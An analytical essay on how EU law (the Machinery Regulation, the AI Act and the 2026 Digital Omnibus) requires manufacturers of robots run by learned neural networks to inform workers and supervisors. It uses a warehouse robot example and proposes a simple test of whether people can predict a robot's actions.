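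Suppose a manufacturer trains a neural network, freezes it and installs it in a robot. The robot's behaviour came from learning, but it doesn't learn after the sale. The recitals, which explain the purpose of the law, give reasons both for and against applying stricter checks to it. In the European Union's original text, one recital justifies stricter checks on self-evolving safety systems by their opacity and dependence on data, and a frozen network has both. Another exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed its behaviour in the ordinary sense.

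This distinction is odd from the point of view of the people nearby, because a frozen network is just as unreadable as one that keeps learning. A frozen network is somewhat easier to get used to, since it doesn't change between updates, but that doesn't help a worker on her first day. If the narrow reading prevails, most of the VLAs and imitation policies that researchers have tested would be exempt from the duty to communicate planned actions, unless they kept learning in use.

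### How manufacturers show that they comply

Manufacturers are responsible for assessing their own machines. They identify the hazards, reduce the risks, put the evidence in a technical file and sign a declaration of conformity. If they follow a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has formally recognised, the authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers can use another solution instead if the technical file shows that it works.

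The European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories that an outside body must assess. Two involve machine learning: safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machines with such systems built in. Both apply only when the learned system ensures a safety function, such as stopping the machine when a person comes near. If the system is built into a machine, the outside body has to assess only that system. A network that decides how an arm reaches for a box would normally not need outside assessment if a conventional sensor handles the emergency stops.

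Under Annex III, if the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. This could matter a great deal for the words "and why". Wulff and colleagues trained a model to describe its next step, but nothing guaranteed that its descriptions would match its movements. A manufacturer could argue that nobody yet knows how to get a truthful explanation from a VLA.

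### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's strictest rules are for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to give instructions to the organisations that will use it. These must include:

- the system's intended purpose
- its level of accuracy, and the measures the provider used to test it
- known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights
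- the measures that allow people to oversee it

The third item would be especially useful for learned robots. In *LIBERO-Plus*, the success rates of several policies collapsed when their cameras were moved. A provider that knew its policy had this weakness would have to disclose it.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, notice unexpected performance, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware that they may tend to rely on the system too much, a tendency the Act calls automation bias.

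The law rightly recognises over-reliance, but the fire experiment suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent it. A provider could also satisfy Article 13 with a table of accurate success rates, but people in Sheidlower and colleagues' study struggled to make correct predictions from such rates.

### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI amends the AI Act and two other laws. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it took effect on 27 July 2026 and set fixed new dates for the high-risk rules, instead of making the dates depend on whether the Commission thought everything was ready. Late technical standards and slow preparations by national governments made compliance more burdensome than expected, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

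| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including the duty to communicate planned actions |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's rules for listed high-risk uses, such as remote biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in certain products, such as medical devices |
| By 2 August 2028 | New requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, under the Machinery Regulation |

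The last row matters most for robots. The Omnibus moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where only a few provisions apply directly, and Articles 13 and 14 are not among them. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that "reflect" the AI Act's high-risk rules and give a consistent level of protection. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, manufacturers will no longer need separate assessments under the two laws, but that the requirements for high-risk AI have not been abandoned.

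This is a sensible simplification if the new requirements are as demanding as the old ones. Until they apply, possibly for more than 18 months after January 2027, manufacturers will have to follow only the Machinery Regulation's own rules on information. The Omnibus also does not specify how closely the Commission must follow the wording of Articles 13 and 14.

Many learned robots may never be subject to the new requirements. An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if the machine needs an outside assessment and the AI system is either a safety component or the machine itself. Under the Omnibus, AI is a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience. A policy that swings a heavy arm could well be a safety component, but the high-risk rules still wouldn't apply if the machine didn't need an outside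 assessment.

### A learned robot in a warehouse

Suppose a company sells a warehouse a wheeled robot whose arm takes boxes off shelves. A frozen neural network chooses the robot's movements, and a conventional laser scanner stops it when someone gets too close. In the manufacturer's tests, the robot dropped one in five boxes wrapped in shiny plastic. It also tends to swing its arm to the left before lifting.

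The instructions must describe the robot's intended use, any training operators need, misuses that experience has shown might occur, and what to do after an accident or breakdown. They must also list the residual risks, those that remain after the manufacturer has made the design as safe as it can and added safeguards. Sales literature must not contradict the instructions on health and safety.

On a plain reading of the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer could still leave out much of what the workers would want to know:

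| Subject | What the manufacturer must provide | What it may leave unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped boxes | A warning, if a falling box could still hurt someone | That one in five shiny boxes falls |
| The swing to the left | Protection against being hit | That the arm swings left, if the safeguards remove the risk |
| The next action | A comprehensible message to operators, if the robot counts as self-evolving | How often the message is wrong |
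| Remote supervision | A live view of the robot and alerts about danger | How many dangerous situations the alerts miss |
| Software updates | The version of any software needed for safe operation | How the robot's ordinary movements have changed |

The first row may be too favorable to the manufacturer. The regulation requires particular attention to preventing a machine from dropping what it holds, so an inspector might not accept a warning in place of a better gripper. But the regulation is about safety, and if the boxes are light and the shelves are low, the drops are mainly a commercial problem.

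The duty to supervisors is the most ambitious of these. Where autonomous mobile machinery needs a remote supervisor, she must get a "complete and accurate view" of its operation and movement. The machine must also alert her to unforeseen or dangerous situations, "present or impending", that require her to intervene. To warn her of impending situations, the machine has to predict them. Runtime monitors such as FIPER still miss some failures, and the regulation sets no limit on how many misses are acceptable. The supervisor can only stop the robot, start it or move it to a safe position, so she needs to know which of these will help.

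The rules are also weak on updates. When a manufacturer first sells a robot, it must consider the risks of any updates it foresees. A change it planned does not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new conformity assessment. If an update makes the arm swing right instead of left, and the scanner still prevents contact, workers may not learn of the change until they see it happen.

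Even if the robot's network isn't high-risk, the AI Act requires the warehouse to take measures to support "AI literacy" among the staff who use it. The Omnibus amended the Act to make explicit that employers don't have to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A training session would probably be enough, whether or not staff could then predict what the robot will do.

### Voluntary grades, and robots that fall over

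IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, takes a more graduated approach. It rates an autonomous system's transparency to users from 0 to 5. In outline, the levels above 0 are:

1. a manual with example situations and the behaviour to expect in them
2. interactive training in which users can rehearse
3. an explanation, on request, of what the system has just done
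4. an explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation
5. a continuous explanation, adapted to the user's needs

Level 4 is close to what a worker needs to predict a robot's behaviour, and the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent. The instructions for use that the regulation requires resemble level 1, but they don't have to include examples of expected behaviour.

A system at a higher level isn't necessarily easier for users to predict, because the standard's levels depend on the system's features rather than on what users learn from them. Level 2 arguably has the best experimental support, because practice with corrections and extra lessons improved people's predictions in the teaching studies. Nobody tested whether R5's live display, which is closer to level 5, also improved predictions.

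A humanoid robot that balances on two legs may fall over if its emergency stop cuts the power, possibly onto the worker who pressed the button. The worker probably expects it to freeze, as most factory arms do. The Machinery Regulation requires emergency stops to work without creating additional risks, but it doesn't specify how a humanoid should meet this requirement. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised its main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025. It has also begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

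### Information without a test of understanding

Neither the planned-actions requirement nor Articles 13 and 14 specify a test of whether people can predict the machine. A manufacturer must show in its technical file that the robot's messages are comprehensible, but it could try to do so with a design review or a satisfaction survey, even though satisfaction ratings were a poor guide in the teaching studies.

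The Machinery Regulation is much stricter about other things. Manufacturers must test protective structures for vehicles that might roll over, and must test whether crop sprayers apply the right amount of pesticide. If a machine's noise at a workstation exceeds 70 decibels, the instructions must give the level, the uncertainty of the measurement and the measurement conditions. The warehouse would therefore get more rigorous information about its robot's noise than about how well people can anticipate what the robot will do.

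This arrangement is defensible. The regulation requires manufacturers to remove hazards where they can, then add safeguards, and only then rely on informing people. A scanner that stops the arm protects a worker whether or not she knew the arm was coming. Testing whether people can predict a robot's movements is also expensive, and about 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized. If the law could require only a better scanner or a prediction test, it should usually require the scanner.

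But even with safeguards, people need to predict what a robot will do when the law relies on them to step in. A remote supervisor has to judge whether stopping the robot will help, and an operator has to understand a message in time to act on it. A basic test for these roles would be fairly cheap. The manufacturer could show 30 people recordings of the robot up to the moment before it acts, including some failures, and ask them what the robot will do next. It could then publish the share of correct answers with a margin of error, as it already does for noise. The Commission could include such a test in the requirements it has to write by August 2028, or ask standards bodies to design one.
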